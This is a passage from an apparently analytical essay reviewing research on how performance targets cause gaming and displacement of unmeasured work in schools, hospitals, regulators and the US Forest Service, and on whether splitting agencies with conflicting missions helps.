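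Organizations can also shift effort from unobserved weeks to observed ones. Chen and Dillender, in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (2025), studied how U.S. nursing homes behave around a central quality inspection. The homes bring in more and better-qualified labor, admit fewer new residents and temporarily discharge more current ones. Nearly all of these changes disappear as soon as the inspection ends.

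The extra staff provide real care while they are there, but sending residents away mainly makes the home look less stretched than it is. Chen and Dillender conclude that the ratings probably don't reflect a home's absolute quality. The ratings still predict which homes are better, so a distorted measure can help people choose between homes even when it is a poor guide to care on an ordinary day.

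### When untested subjects improve

The strongest evidence against the claim that measured work displaces unmeasured work comes from schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. In *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) randomly divided 300 government-run rural primary schools into three groups of 100. In one group, teachers earned a bonus based on how much their own pupils improved in mathematics and language. In another, the bonus depended on the school's average improvement. The third group had no bonuses.

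In the first year, teachers received 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement beyond the first five. A 10-point gain earned 2,500 rupees, almost a third of a month's salary. The average bonus was meant to be small, about 3 percent of annual pay.

After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in the comparison schools. The average of the two, 0.22, would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. By then, the gain was 0.28 standard deviations with individual bonuses and 0.15 with group bonuses.

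Pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in science and 0.18 higher in social studies. Those scores should have fallen if teachers had taken time from these subjects, which would have been easy because one teacher usually taught every subject to a class. The effect also seems to have lasted, since pupils who spent all five years of primary school under the individual bonus scored 0.52 higher in science and 0.30 higher in social studies.

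Muralidharan and Sundararaman looked for the reason by comparing pupils' unexpected gains across subjects. Pupils who had improved more than predicted in mathematics and language also did better in science and social studies, and once the researchers accounted for this, being in a bonus school made almost no further difference. The teachers apparently did nothing special for the unrewarded subjects. Children who read better learned more from their other textbooks, so the subjects were complements in the multitask model.

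Teachers could also have replaced real teaching with drilling for the exam, which worries most critics of test-based pay. To check for this, the researchers included some questions that followed the format of the textbook exercises and others that tested the same skill in an unfamiliar way. Pupils in the bonus schools did better on both types, and also on questions that had never appeared in an earlier test.

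A bonus was unusually likely to help in these schools. An earlier national survey had found a quarter of Indian teachers absent on any given day and fewer than half teaching. The bonus didn't improve attendance, but teachers who were present taught more, and more effectively. When people start from so little effort, a reward may do more good than harm even if it distorts their work somewhat. The result is weaker evidence about conscientious schools, where every hour already goes to something useful. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite two experiments, in New York and Tennessee, in which performance pay had no effect on learning.

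### The dispute over English waiting times

The best-known dispute about targets concerns England's National Health Service (NHS). From 2001, the government published an annual star rating for each NHS organization, based on about 50 kinds of targets, a few of them key. Managers of organizations that did badly could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood called this system "targets and terror".

Reported performance improved substantially. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004. In March 2003, almost no patients in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings.

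Bevan and Hood doubted that all of the reported improvement in emergency waiting times was real. They found reports of hospitals drafting in extra staff and canceling operations while officials were measuring emergency waits. Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entering. The ambulances could not answer other calls while they waited. Another target required hospitals to give emergency patients a bed within 12 hours, and some complied by moving trolleys into hallways and calling them beds.

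In the most harmful case, a major hospital displaced unmeasured work without falsifying any data. It met its target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. A parliamentary committee heard that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and this was probably an underestimate.

These examples came from inquiries, spot checks and anecdotes. Nobody had audited the figures systematically, so Bevan and Hood couldn't say how much of the improvement was genuine. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) tried to find out using records of individual hospital stays in England and Scotland from 1997 to 2004, excluding the year when control over health policy passed to the separate countries. England and Scotland had shared a health policy before then, but only England adopted the strict targets.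 If waits changed more in England than in Scotland, the targets were the likely cause.

By this comparison, the targets cut the average wait for planned treatment by 13 days and the wait at the 90th percentile by 55 days. English hospitals also admitted 11 percent more planned patients than they would have without the targets, so they didn't shorten waits just by turning people away.

After allowing for the existing trend, average waits rose by about 12 days in Scotland and hardly changed in England, so the 13-day estimate depends on assuming that English waits would otherwise have risen as well. Similar trends in Wales and Northern Ireland make this assumption plausible.

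Propper and colleagues then checked whether hospitals had neglected other work. They found no reduction in emergency admissions and no sign that hospitals were sending planned patients home early. The shortest waits got longer, but only by about a day. Hospitals under pressure did some manipulation of the lists by suspending patients, which stopped their waiting time from counting, or by removing them altogether. Suspensions can't explain the shorter waits, though, because the researchers counted every day from the decision to admit a patient until the admission. The quality of care did not fall on their measures, which were mostly death rates, and on some of these it improved.

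Both papers can be right. Bevan and Hood show that gaming and harmful neglect occurred in some places, while Propper and colleagues show that neither was widespread enough to cancel out the national gains. But death rates are a crude test of neglect because they exclude nonfatal cases, such as a patient who goes blind while waiting for a follow-up appointment or one who survives a wait in an ambulance.

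A second comparison separates the effect of the threats from the effect of the targets. In *Naming & Shaming* (2009), Bevan, who had documented the gaming, worked with Besley and Burchardi to compare England with Wales, which also had waiting-list targets. The main difference after 2001 was how hospitals were treated when they missed their targets. Propper and colleagues report that this line of research also found that the English regime reduced waiting times.

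A study quoted in Club Troppo's *When big brother knows best* (2018) found that the four-hour rule for emergency departments cut waits by 19 minutes for the patients it affected. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them to expensive hospital beds, which the researchers describe as a distortion of medical decisions. Yet deaths fell by 14 percent, and the evidence suggests that this was due to shorter waits rather than the extra admissions. Speed was easier to measure than survival, the goal that mattered, but faster treatment often does emergency patients more good, so the two goals conflicted less than critics had feared.

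### Clean water at the monitoring station

Hospitals and schools are public organizations, but their staff provide services rather than regulate an industry. Evidence about regulators is closer to the case of the aviation engineer, and some of the best comes from studies of rivers in China.

China built a national network of water-monitoring stations in the 1990s, mainly for scientific purposes. In 2003 the central government began linking the readings to local leaders' promotions. A station detects only pollution from upstream, so an official who wants a good reading has a strong reason to clean up a factory just upstream but almost no reason to clean up an identical one just downstream.

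*Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) compares factories on either side of 161 water-monitoring stations between 2000 and 2007, using production data for 17,726 firms and emissions data for 9,797. It measures pollution by chemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen needed to break down the organic matter in the water. By this measure, polluting firms just upstream emitted at least 57 percent less than those just downstream. They were also at least 24 percent less productive, because officials had pressed them to spend money on cleaning equipment that added nothing to output.

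Several details suggest that officials' career incentives caused the productivity gap. The gap appeared only after 2003 and only in polluting industries. It was concentrated in cities whose leaders had a prospect of promotion, and it faded within a few kilometers of the monitoring station, beyond which a factory's pollution hardly affects the reading. Upstream firms even paid more in emission fees than downstream firms, although they polluted less.

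This is strong evidence that officials regulated to improve the monitor readings rather than the whole river. It is weaker evidence of displacement, because a gap between neighboring factories doesn't show that enforcement downstream got worse. Officials may have left the downstream factories alone before 2003 and continued to do so. The measure was distorted in Baker's sense, since it rewarded clean water at one point when the government wanted clean water everywhere.

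The choice of pollutant caused a similar problem on the Yangtze River, which Chen, Kahn and colleagues studied in *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China*. Regulators concentrated on chemical oxygen demand, so local officials had little incentive to make costly efforts against other pollutants, including more harmful ones. Stricter rules in some places than others also pushed polluting activity upstream, where it did more damage to areas downstream.

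### Who records the numbers?

Unlike displacement, gaming depends less on whether tasks compete than on whether the people under pressure also produce the data.

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) used an algorithm to detect classrooms in Chicago's public schools where teachers or administrators had altered pupils' answer sheets. The algorithm combined unexpected swings in a class's scores with suspicious answer patterns, such as a run of identical responses from many pupils. The data came from the Iowa Test scores of pupils in grades 3 to 7 (NBER, *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*). Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year, and that it responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

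A teacher who changes answers after the test has falsified a measure, but the quality of their science teaching may not have changed. This study therefore doesn't show that testing crowds out good teaching, though people sometimes cite it as proof.

In the Andhra Pradesh trial, outside teams, not teachers, gave the tests and checked each child's identity, and supervisors had the tests graded centrally the same day. A child who took the first test but missed the last one counted as having made no progress, so teachers gained nothing by keeping weak pupils at home. The researchers found two cases of cheating in the second year and excluded both. The contrast with Chicago suggests that such precautions work, although the pressure on teachers differed too.

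English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and they recorded their own response times. Investigators found that a third of services had "corrected" times to bring them under the limit. In a typical case, the records showed a spike of arrivals at about eight minutes and very few just after. Services also decided which calls counted as life-threatening, and the share ranged from less than 10 percent of emergency calls to more than half.

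Other cases are less certain. *Under pressure* (2019), a study of nursing-home ratings based partly on homes' own reports, considers false reporting a strong possibility but found no direct proof. In testimony to the US Senate, Lu (2023) described choosing healthier patients as another way to improve a score without providing better care.

Making data harder to fake may increase displacement. An official who can invent a good reading doesn't need to clean the river or take inspectors away from other work. In China, He and colleagues found that the gap between upstream and downstream firms was especially large at automated stations, which are harder to tamper with. They infer that officials had been manipulating the readings at manual stations. Automation made the readings more accurate but didn't make them a better measure of what the government wanted. Once faking became difficult, officials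 had to clean up the factories that affected the reading, and the difference in how they treated neighboring firms grew.

### Which conditions predict displacement?

The multitask model predicts displacement when tasks are substitutes, when nobody checks the unrewarded work, and when the reward is strong. The table sorts the main results by these conditions.

| Setting | Were the tasks substitutes? | Did anyone check the unrewarded work? | What was the reward? | What happened to the unrewarded work? |
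|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese factories, flat wage | Yes | Hardly | A large bonus | Defects rose |
| Chinese factories, piece rate | Probably | Hardly | A large bonus on top of piece rates | No significant change |
| US nursing homes | Apparently | Not through the published scores | More customers | Unpublished scores fell |
| Indian schools | No, complements | Yes, but with no reward | About 3 percent of annual pay | Untested subjects improved |
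| English planned care | In some clinics | Partly | Managers' jobs | No general decline, but serious local harm |
| Chinese rivers | Unclear | Not by the same station | Career advancement | Much more pollution downstream than upstream |

The first column is the hardest to fill in fairly. Calling tasks substitutes whenever the unrewarded one suffers and complements whenever it improves would make the theory impossible to refute. The Indian study partly avoids this problem because it shows that gains in the untested subjects followed gains in the tested ones. In most other settings, researchers have inferred the relationship between tasks from the outcome.

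Whether anyone checks the unrewarded work seems to matter a great deal. The factory workers lowered quality when nobody could trace their mistakes, while the windshield installers, who had to pay for theirs, did not. This biases the research, because researchers can usually study unrewarded work only if somebody already keeps records of it, and people are less likely to neglect work that leaves a record. Hong and colleagues had to hire secret inspectors to avoid this problem, and they found some of the clearest evidence of displacement. Displacement is therefore probably more common than a count of published studies suggests, especially in work such as accident prevention that leaves little trace.

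The strength of incentives is difficult to compare across settings, for example between the risk of losing a job in an English hospital and a 40 percent bonus for a day. Comparisons within a single setting are more informative, and they support the model's prediction that measurement alone doesn't shift effort. Chinese stations had measured water quality for years before 2003, but officials began to treat upstream factories differently only when their careers depended on the readings. In Andhra Pradesh, the researchers also tested pupils in schools that had no bonus, sent those schools detailed reports on the results and visited them regularly. Pupils there learned no more than pupils in schools the researchers had left alone.

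## Do agencies with conflicting missions perform worse?

Studies of teachers, factory workers and hospitals show what happens to particular tasks over a few years. It is harder to establish whether conflicting missions harm a whole agency. Some researchers have followed one agency for decades, while others have scored many agencies and compared those with conflicting missions to the rest.

The U.S. Forest Service, which manages nearly 193 million acres of public land, has one of the longest and best-documented records among agencies with conflicting missions. It is also Biber's main example.

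### Timber first

In 1897 Congress gave the national forests two purposes: protecting water supplies and providing timber. Gifford Pinchot, who founded the Forest Service a few years later, taught its staff that forests were there to be used. Pinchot had also done much to create the American forestry profession, which concentrated on growing and harvesting timber. In the 1950s more than 90 percent of the agency's professional employees were foresters. According to Biber, the agency moved them from post to post so that they would feel loyal to the Service rather than to any one place, and it filled its senior jobs from within.

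Congress then widened the mission. The Multiple-Use Sustained-Yield Act of 1960 added recreation, grazing, wildlife and fish. The National Forest Management Act of 1976 required the agency to maintain a diversity of plants and animals and to protect soil and scenery. Congress passed the 1976 law partly because courts had questioned the agency's power to clear-cut (fell all the trees in an area) and partly because the public wanted less clear-cutting. Many of the new goals were substitutes for timber, since the agency cannot clear-cut a hillside and also preserve it as wilderness.

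Logging stayed high for another thirty years. The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Timber Harvesting on Federal Lands* (2022). A board foot is a piece of wood one foot square and one inch thick.

| Period | Yearly harvest from national forests, in billions of board feet | Share of U.S. timber |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1940s | 1 to 3 | 2% (1940) |
| 1950s | Rising | 9% (1952) |
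| 1960s and 1970s | More than 10 in some years | 16% (1962 and 1970) |
| 1980s | A dip, then more than 12 in some years | 13% (1986) |
| 1990s | Falling steeply | 5% (1997) |
| Since 2004 | 2 to 3 | 2% of wood and paper products (2011) |

From 1945 to 1970, the timber harvest on national forests grew by more than 5 percent a year, twice as fast as the national economy, according to *Managing Multiple Uses on National Forests, 1905-1995*. The harvest dipped around 1980. Two recessions had probably reduced the demand for lumber, and earlier clear-cutting had left fewer trees on the most productive land, so the dip may have had little to do with wildlife.

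The agency built timber into its management much more firmly than its other goals. Field staff had timber quotas, and supervisors judged them by whether they could "get the cut out." For many years, until 2000, planning rules required a specific quantity of timber for each forest but set only a general requirement for viable wildlife populations. Some computer models planners used in the 1970s and 1980s included a minimum harvest regardless of its effect on other resources. In a 1990 survey that Biber cites, employees described the agency as heavily focused on timber.

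Protecting the northern spotted owl is an example of a goal that was harder to measure. The owl depends on the old-growth forests of the Pacific Northwest, and in the 1970s wildlife biologists began to warn that logging threatened it. Counting scarce, secretive birds is expensive. In the mid-1980s one researcher estimated that fully tracking yearly changes in one major bird species in one national forest could cost more than a million dollars a year.

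Cost was one obstacle, but some officials also did not want to know more about the owl because the findings could only get in the way of planned logging, according to Steven Yaffee's history of the dispute, on which Biber relies. They then cited the lack of adequate data as a reason not to change their plans. In 1991 the General Accounting Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the agency spent very little on protecting wildlife and usually skipped the monitoring it had promised in its forest plans.

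Outsiders eventually forced the Forest Service to change. The government listed the owl under the Endangered Species Act in 1990. The next year a federal judge in Seattle, William Dwyer, blocked new timber sales in the owl's habitat until the agency adopted a plan that complied with the 1976 law. Clear-cutting in the agency's Pacific Northwest region fell from 81,499 acres in 1989 to five acres in 2013, according to *Not Your Father's Forest Service* (2014). Hoberg, in *Science, Politics, and U.S. Forest Law*, treats a new planning rule in November 2000 as the culmination of nearly a decade of flux in the agency's mission.

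Protecting the owl may not explain the whole decline. The Congressional Research Service also mentions weaker demand, volatile prices, new management priorities, more frequent lawsuits, and the poorer timber that remained after decades of heavy cutting. It says the effect of each factor is unsettled.

### Did the agency do what its principals wanted?

Biber interprets this history as showing that the agency was slow to take up goals it could not easily measure. But Biber also takes seriously the possibility that the Forest Service may have kept cutting trees because the people in charge of it wanted timber instead.

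Members of the appropriations subcommittees that funded the Forest Service came disproportionately from timber-producing states and districts, and they pressed it to maintain or increase timber harvests. In the late 1970s and 1980s, Congress favored timber sales over other programs when it set the agency's budget. The agency also kept part of the proceeds from timber, which paid for roads and staff. The Reagan administration added pressure through its appointees and the budget, and in 1982 it began to revise the planning rule that the agency had issued three years earlier, according to *Managing Multiple Uses on National Forests, 1905-1995*. In the spotted owl case, Judge Dwyer wrote that the violations reflected decisions by higher authorities in the executive branch and were not the doing of scientists, foresters and rangers.

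A law that adds a goal is also weaker evidence of what Congress wants than it seems. *Structured to Fail* (Carrigan 2012), a study of regulators that also have other jobs, cites the political scientist David Mayhew, who argued that voters reward legislators more for their positions than for their results, so Congress may pass statutes that are "long on goals but short on means". For example, a legislator could please two sets of voters by voting for wildlife in 1976 and for more logging in every budget afterwards.

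Holmström and Milgrom's model gives another reason to suspect the principals. A principal who values a task but can't measure it should weaken the reward for the task that competes with it. The people who set timber quotas and judged staff by them did the opposite. After years of public protest about clear-cutting, they probably foresaw the effect on wildlife and thought the timber was worth it.

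However, "they" were only part of Congress. Appropriations committees could put timber volumes in the reports that accompany spending bills, and the full Congress can amend a bill but not a committee's report. A majority that wanted more protection for wildlife could therefore lose to a small group that wanted timber, without voting on the question.

Some of the evidence points to causes inside the agency instead. In the 1920s and 1930s, the Forest Service kept prioritizing timber on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington State, even though this helped it lose the land to the more preservation-minded National Park Service. In its plans from the 1920s through the 1980s, it regularly sought larger timber harvests, under presidents of both parties. Surveys in the early 1980s found that its staff generally favored timber over environmental protection, although a smaller study of district rangers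 found them more balanced. This evidence fits Wilson's account of a strong sense of mission at least as well as it fits an explanation based on measurement.

In a survey published in 1994, employees thought the agency should put wildlife and recreation first, but said that timber still came first in practice. If most of the staff wanted other priorities by the early 1990s, culture can no longer have been the main reason timber came first. Rewards and orders from above are the likelier causes.

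### How to tell a measurement problem from a preference

A forest can end up depleted because legislators can't see what is happening to its wildlife or because they don't care. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need cases in which measurement changed but political preferences didn't, or the reverse.

The harvest figures offer a rough test of this kind. Timber was about as easy to count in 1940 as in 1985, yet the harvest rose from at most 3 billion board feet to more than 12 billion, then fell below 3 billion. How easy timber is to count can't explain these swings. Demand, law and politics changed far more over the same period.

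Biber replies that the Forest Service was devoted to timber even before the war, when it cut little, because it was saving its trees for when private supplies ran out. That may be right, but it makes the theory difficult to test, since both cutting trees and leaving them standing would then count as evidence of a focus on timber.

A cleaner test would improve how the neglected goal is measured and change nothing else. Suppose the agency had obtained good owl counts in 1980, with no lawsuit and the same president and committees. If officials had then protected the owl, that would suggest they had neglected it earlier because they lacked good data, whereas ignoring the counts would suggest they preferred other goals. But better data, the owl's new legal status and the court order all came within a few years of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

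A legislature that wants to protect wildlife but can't observe it has a reason to pay for monitoring, so if it funds timber sales year after year but not monitoring, it probably doesn't mind not knowing how the wildlife is doing. Researchers could also compare national forests. If rangers neglected wildlife just as much in forests outside the appropriators' districts, pressure to please those districts would be a less convincing explanation.

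Since 2025 the principals' preference has been much clearer. President Trump took office promising to increase logging in the national forests, and in July 2025 Congress required the Forest Service to sell at least 250 million board feet more each year than the year before, through 2034. If logging now rises at the expense of wildlife, the agency will be doing what its principals want.

The timber harvest has not risen so far. Heller (2025), in *Trump's timber production goals fall short*, reported that the national forests cut 2.52 billion board feet in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, down from 2.66 billion the year before. Sales rose slightly, to 2.95 billion. It is too early to judge the policy, because buyers generally have up to three years to cut the timber they have bought. But the result so far shows that a goal with strong political support and an easily counted output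 is not necessarily easy to achieve. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that natural disasters had shifted the Forest Service's priorities in earlier years and hit areas where it had planned sales.

The Forest Service case therefore supports Biber's description better than his explanation. Timber dominated for many years after Congress added other goals, but political preference probably influenced the amount of logging more than measurement did. Measurement is more useful for explaining why the agency managed its staff by timber quotas and why it took so long to find out how logging was affecting the owl.

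### Comparing many agencies at once

A study of one agency can't show whether conflicting missions usually harm performance. In *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, Carrigan (2018) studied a broad set of U.S. federal agencies and found that those with more programs performed worse. The main reason was conflict over a program's *target*, meaning the people or firms it acts on. An agency with more programs is more likely to have one that must support a target and another that must restrain it. For example, logging companies are the Forest Service's customers, but the agency must also limit how much they cut.

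In his 2012 dissertation, a forerunner of the 2018 article, Carrigan asked more narrowly whether agencies that combine regulation with other work do worse than agencies that don't. The dissertation's estimates are not those of the article, but they give an idea of the size of the effect and how to measure it.

The performance data come from the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), which the White House budget office used from 2002 to 2008 to grade nearly every federal program. The office's examiners worked with the agencies to grade each program's purpose, planning, management and results. Carrigan used only the results score, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how far a program met its goals. For each of 144 agencies, Carrigan averaged these scores, giving more weight to programs with more money.

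The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work scored 47.9 on average, and the other 106 scored 56.9. When Carrigan controlled for differences in funding and in how liberal or conservative outside experts considered the agencies, the gap was 9.5 points, about a fifth of the combined agencies' average score. The gap was the same size in a second comparison that controlled for funding and each agency's department.

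In mixed agencies, regulatory programs and other programs scored almost the same, 49.0 and 48.2. If these agencies neglected regulation in favor of more visible work, their regulatory programs should have scored lower. Instead, mixed agencies seem to do somewhat badly at everything. This fits the career model of Dewatripont and colleagues, in which an added mission weakens officials' incentives overall, but not the claim that agencies favor easily measured goals. The support for the model is only indirect, because PART graded results and the model is about effort.

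Agencies that combined research, grants, loans or large purchases with other kinds of programs did not score significantly worse than the rest. But agencies that combined services delivered directly by federal employees with other programs scored 11 points lower. The 2018 finding about targets may help explain why agencies that combine regulation with other programs score lower, since a regulator's job is to restrain people whom its other programs may exist to help.

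### Are unclear goals to blame?

Public administration scholars usually explain such results by saying that staff with too many goals don't know which come first. Young Han Chun and Hal Rainey tried to measure this in two papers published in 2005, the first titled *Goal Ambiguity in U.S. Federal Agencies*. They rated how ambiguous each agency's goals were, using the plans and performance reports that agencies must send to Congress. One measure, *priority goal ambiguity*, was the uncertainty that comes from having many goals and no clear order among them. They found that regulators had more ambiguous goals than other agencies in some respects, which makes sense when success means that something bad didn't happen. Their second paper linked ambiguous goals to poorer performance.

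A goal that looks vague to a researcher may be clear to the people who work on it, or the reverse. Carrigan therefore used a survey that asked federal employees whether they knew how their work related to their agency's goals and priorities. In mixed agencies, 29 percent strongly agreed, compared with 32 percent in other agencies. Agencies where more employees strongly agreed also tended to perform better. A share 7 percentage points higher predicted a score about 4 points higher.

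However, unclear goals explained only about 14 percent of the gap. Once Carrigan took clarity into account, the penalty for mixing regulation with other work fell from 9.5 points to 8.2. After controlling for each agency's department, Carrigan found that clarity made almost no difference to performance. Departments with clearer goals may also differ in some other way that improves their scores.

In the 2018 article, Carrigan found that staff were generally less sure of their agency's priorities when its programs both supported and restrained the same target, and that this uncertainty helped explain why such agencies did worse. Having many goals may therefore do little harm if the agency doesn't have to both help and police the same company.

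Jung (2009) measured goal ambiguity in 767 federal programs and found that its different forms are related to different factors, such as a program's size and the quality of its planning. A clearer mission statement may therefore fix one kind of ambiguity and leave the others unchanged.

### What official scores leave out

PART scores depended partly on the administration that gave them. Agencies with a conservative reputation scored higher. The difference in reputation between the Department of Labor and the more conservative Department of the Interior, for example, corresponds to about 11 points, more than the penalty for mixing regulation with other work. The higher scores could reflect bias, or agencies may have performed better under a president who shared their outlook.

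Carrigan's controls deal with much of this problem, but perhaps not all of it. *Government Reform, Political Ideology, and Administrative Burden* found that managers in liberal agencies were more likely to say that PART took a lot of time and effort. *Administrative Reform, Political Ideology, and Bureaucratic Effort* traces part of the extra effort to regulatory programs, which had more demanding reviews. A report from the IBM Center for The Business of Government warned that even well-run programs with good results could get a poor rating unless their staff worked hard to master the questionnaire. So an agency with too many tasks might score badly because it had less time for the paperwork.

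The scores are even less reliable as evidence about goals that are hard to measure. Suppose examiners had graded the Forest Service in 1985 on a timber target and a general promise to look after wildlife. An official who met the target and ignored the owl would have had figures to show the examiners, while one who cut less to protect the owl would have missed the target and had no owl counts to show for it. A score based on stated goals can therefore reward the neglect that researchers want to detect.

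This worry is realistic because many programs had little solid evidence to offer. Heinrich (2012) examined what 95 federal health programs submitted for their PART reviews. Most of the evidence was internal and qualitative, and about half of the programs that submitted any had not assessed how they compared with similar programs. A low score could therefore mean that a program did poor work or that it couldn't prove its good work.

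Averaging can also hide a sharp decline in a small program. If the score of a wildlife program with 5 percent of an agency's budget dropped by 40 points, the agency's overall score would fall by only 2 points. Carrigan's separate scores for regulatory and other programs reduce this problem, but they can't reveal neglect within a program. Regulators could have met their targets for the number of inspections while making each inspection less thorough.

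In *Obtaining Comparable Measures of Organizational Performance*, Krause and Lewis (2025) offer a newer way to compare U.S. agencies. Better overall scores would help show whether agencies with conflicting missions do worse, but not which goals they neglect. Finding that out requires checking the neglected work directly, as the secret inspectors did in the Chinese factories. The 1991 audit of the Forest Service came closer to such a check than a PART score could, because the auditors looked at whether the agency had done the wildlife monitoring it had promised.

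### Do hard jobs attract more goals?

Even if performance could be measured perfectly, it would be hard to tell whether conflicting missions make agencies perform worse. Legislatures may give an agency several goals because its job is already difficult. Loggers, hikers, ranchers and owls all use the same forests, and managing them would be hard even if Congress had given the Forest Service a single goal. Researchers comparing agencies could then mistakenly attribute to the number of goals a problem caused by competing uses of the land.

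Carrigan considers one version of this objection, that the budget office might have made mixed agencies set harder targets. That seems unlikely, because examiners graded each program separately and agencies had to consult outside parties about their strategic goals. But some work may be harder no matter which agency does it or how fairly examiners grade it, and controls for funding, politics and department can't fully account for that.

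Politics could also cause both the conflict and the poor performance. The political scientist Terry Moe argued that politicians sometimes make agencies inefficient on purpose, because a slow agency is easier to control. If Moe is right, some agencies have conflicting missions because politicians wanted them to be weak, and those politicians may have weakened them in other ways.

Another bias could make Carrigan's comparison understate the harm. Governments sometimes break up agencies that fail, as the Interior Department did with its offshore oil regulator after the Gulf oil spill of 2010. If they often did this before 2002, the worst mixed agencies would already have disappeared from his data.

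PART can't show how an agency's performance changes when it gains or loses a mission, because the budget office re-graded only some programs each year, so each year's agency score partly repeats the previous year's. Congress therefore can't assume that splitting a mixed agency would raise its performance by 9.5 points, or at all.

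## Can splitting agencies or adding outside checks protect the neglected goal?

Congress has often split agencies whose missions conflict. In 1974 it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed nuclear power and regulated its safety, and gave the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 2002 it divided the Immigration and Naturalization Service, putting the officials who help immigrants with applications in a different agency from those who enforce immigration law. According to Biber, splitting is the remedy that economists and political scientists suggest most often. The multitask model supports splitting, but for a narrower reason than reformers usually give.

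### One person per task

Holmström and Milgrom consider an employer with two identical employees and a large number of small tasks. The employer decides who does what and how much to pay for measured performance on each task. An hour from either employee is equally useful, and every task is equally tiring.

Under Proposition 5, the employer should never make two employees responsible for the same task. If two engineers share responsibility for certifying two types of aircraft, luck in the performance measure for each type affects both engineers' pay, so the employer has to compensate them for four risks. If each engineer takes one type, they can work the same hours and certify the same aircraft, but the employer has to compensate them for only two risks.

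Under Proposition 6, the employer should give the hardest-to-measure tasks to the employee with the lighter workload and weaker rewards, and the easiest-to-measure tasks to the other. Every task is equally tiring, so all of an employee's tasks must pay equally well per hour. The last hour of a long day is the most tiring, so the busier employee needs a stronger reward for every task, including those with noisy measures. Under Proposition 7, as long as some tasks are harder to measure than others, the best jobs are always unequal in workload and rewards, even though the employees are identical.

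Suppose an agency needs three hours of certification, which it can measure perfectly, and one hour of inspection, for which r·s² (risk aversion times noise) is 1. Working T hours costs an engineer T²/2, so the last hour costs T, and the reward per hour must also be T. If both engineers work two hours, their effort costs 4 in total, and the one who inspects needs a risk premium of 2, which makes 6. If one engineer does all the certification and the other only inspects, effort costs more, 5, because one of them works three times as long as the other. But the inspector's reward falls from 2 to 1 and the risk premium falls to 0.5, so the total is 5.5. (Letting the inspector do 20 minutes of certification as well would reduce it slightly further.)

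These propositions assume the employer has already decided how much attention each task should get, and separation is the cheapest way to get it, so they don't show that separation leads to more inspection. A legislature that doesn't much want inspections could split the agency and still get very few. Separation also leaves inspectors with weak rewards, so their work depends heavily on professional pride and career concerns.

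Holmström and Milgrom acknowledge that their model "caricatures the problem of how jobs are constructed". It assumes that the employer can divide tasks however it likes, but nobody can make one inspector responsible for speed and another for care during the same inspection. The model also leaves out tasks that complement each other. If investigating accidents teaches engineers what to look for when they review new designs, separating the two jobs loses that knowledge.

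### One agency or two?

Michael Ting's *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies* (2002) examines how a single principal, such as a legislature, decides whether to give tasks to one agency or divide them among several. Biber cites Ting for the argument that many unusual divisions of work in government make sense as a way to keep conflicting tasks apart.

Splitting an agency can protect the neglected mission's budget, but it duplicates overhead. Suppose Congress has $100 million for aviation, and a single agency would spend $80 million on certification and $20 million on inspection. Congress could instead create two agencies with $50 million each, but each would spend $10 million on its own lawyers, computers and managers. Each mission would then get $40 million, which doubles spending on inspection and halves spending on certification. Congress should split the agency only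 if it values an extra dollar of inspection more than twice as much as a dollar of certification. If the single agency would have divided the money 55 to 45, the split would leave both missions with less.

Congress could also keep one agency and reserve half of its budget for inspection. That avoids the duplicated costs, but the agency's head could still give inspectors other work or promote only those who had done well in certification. A separate agency prevents this, but not interference by a department head or president in charge of both agencies, as the history of offshore oil regulation in the United States shows.

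### The Minerals Management Service

In 1982 the Interior Department combined offshore oil leasing, safety and revenue collection in one agency, partly because separating them had failed. Until then, the Bureau of Land Management sold the leases, and the Geological Survey supervised drilling and collected royalties, the government's share of the revenue. A commission found that the Geological Survey, whose staff were mostly scientists, was losing several hundred million dollars a year because it failed to collect royalties and to stop companies from taking oil without reporting it. In January 1982 Interior Secretary James Watt created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) to collect the revenue, and later that year he gave it offshore leasing and safety as well. The House Appropriations Committee supported the change, and reported that dividing the work had often caused "neglect, duplication,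 and turf wars".

On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig leased by BP, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven people died, and millions of barrels of oil spilled. Many critics blamed the design of the Minerals Management Service (MMS). Its revenue depended on oil production, which strict safety rules might slow down, and it had to police the same companies to which it leased the seabed. Investigators had also found that some of its revenue staff took gifts from oil companies, and that inspectors in one Louisiana office went on hunting and fishing trips with them. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced the agency's breakup within a month. By October 2011, an Office of Natural Resources Revenue collected the money, a Bureau of Ocean Energy Management handled leasing, and a Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement handled safety.

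Carrigan compared federal agencies and found that mixed regulators scored worse on average, but concludes that in this case the revenue role contributed much less to weak safety regulation than most people believe. The MMS already kept revenue collection well apart from offshore regulation. In 2008, more than half of its accounting and budget staff worked in Colorado and fewer than 1 percent in Louisiana, where most of its engineers and scientists were. This separation also caused problems. For example, when an oil company corrected its production figures, offshore staff did not pass the correction on to royalty staff, who might not discover it for several years.

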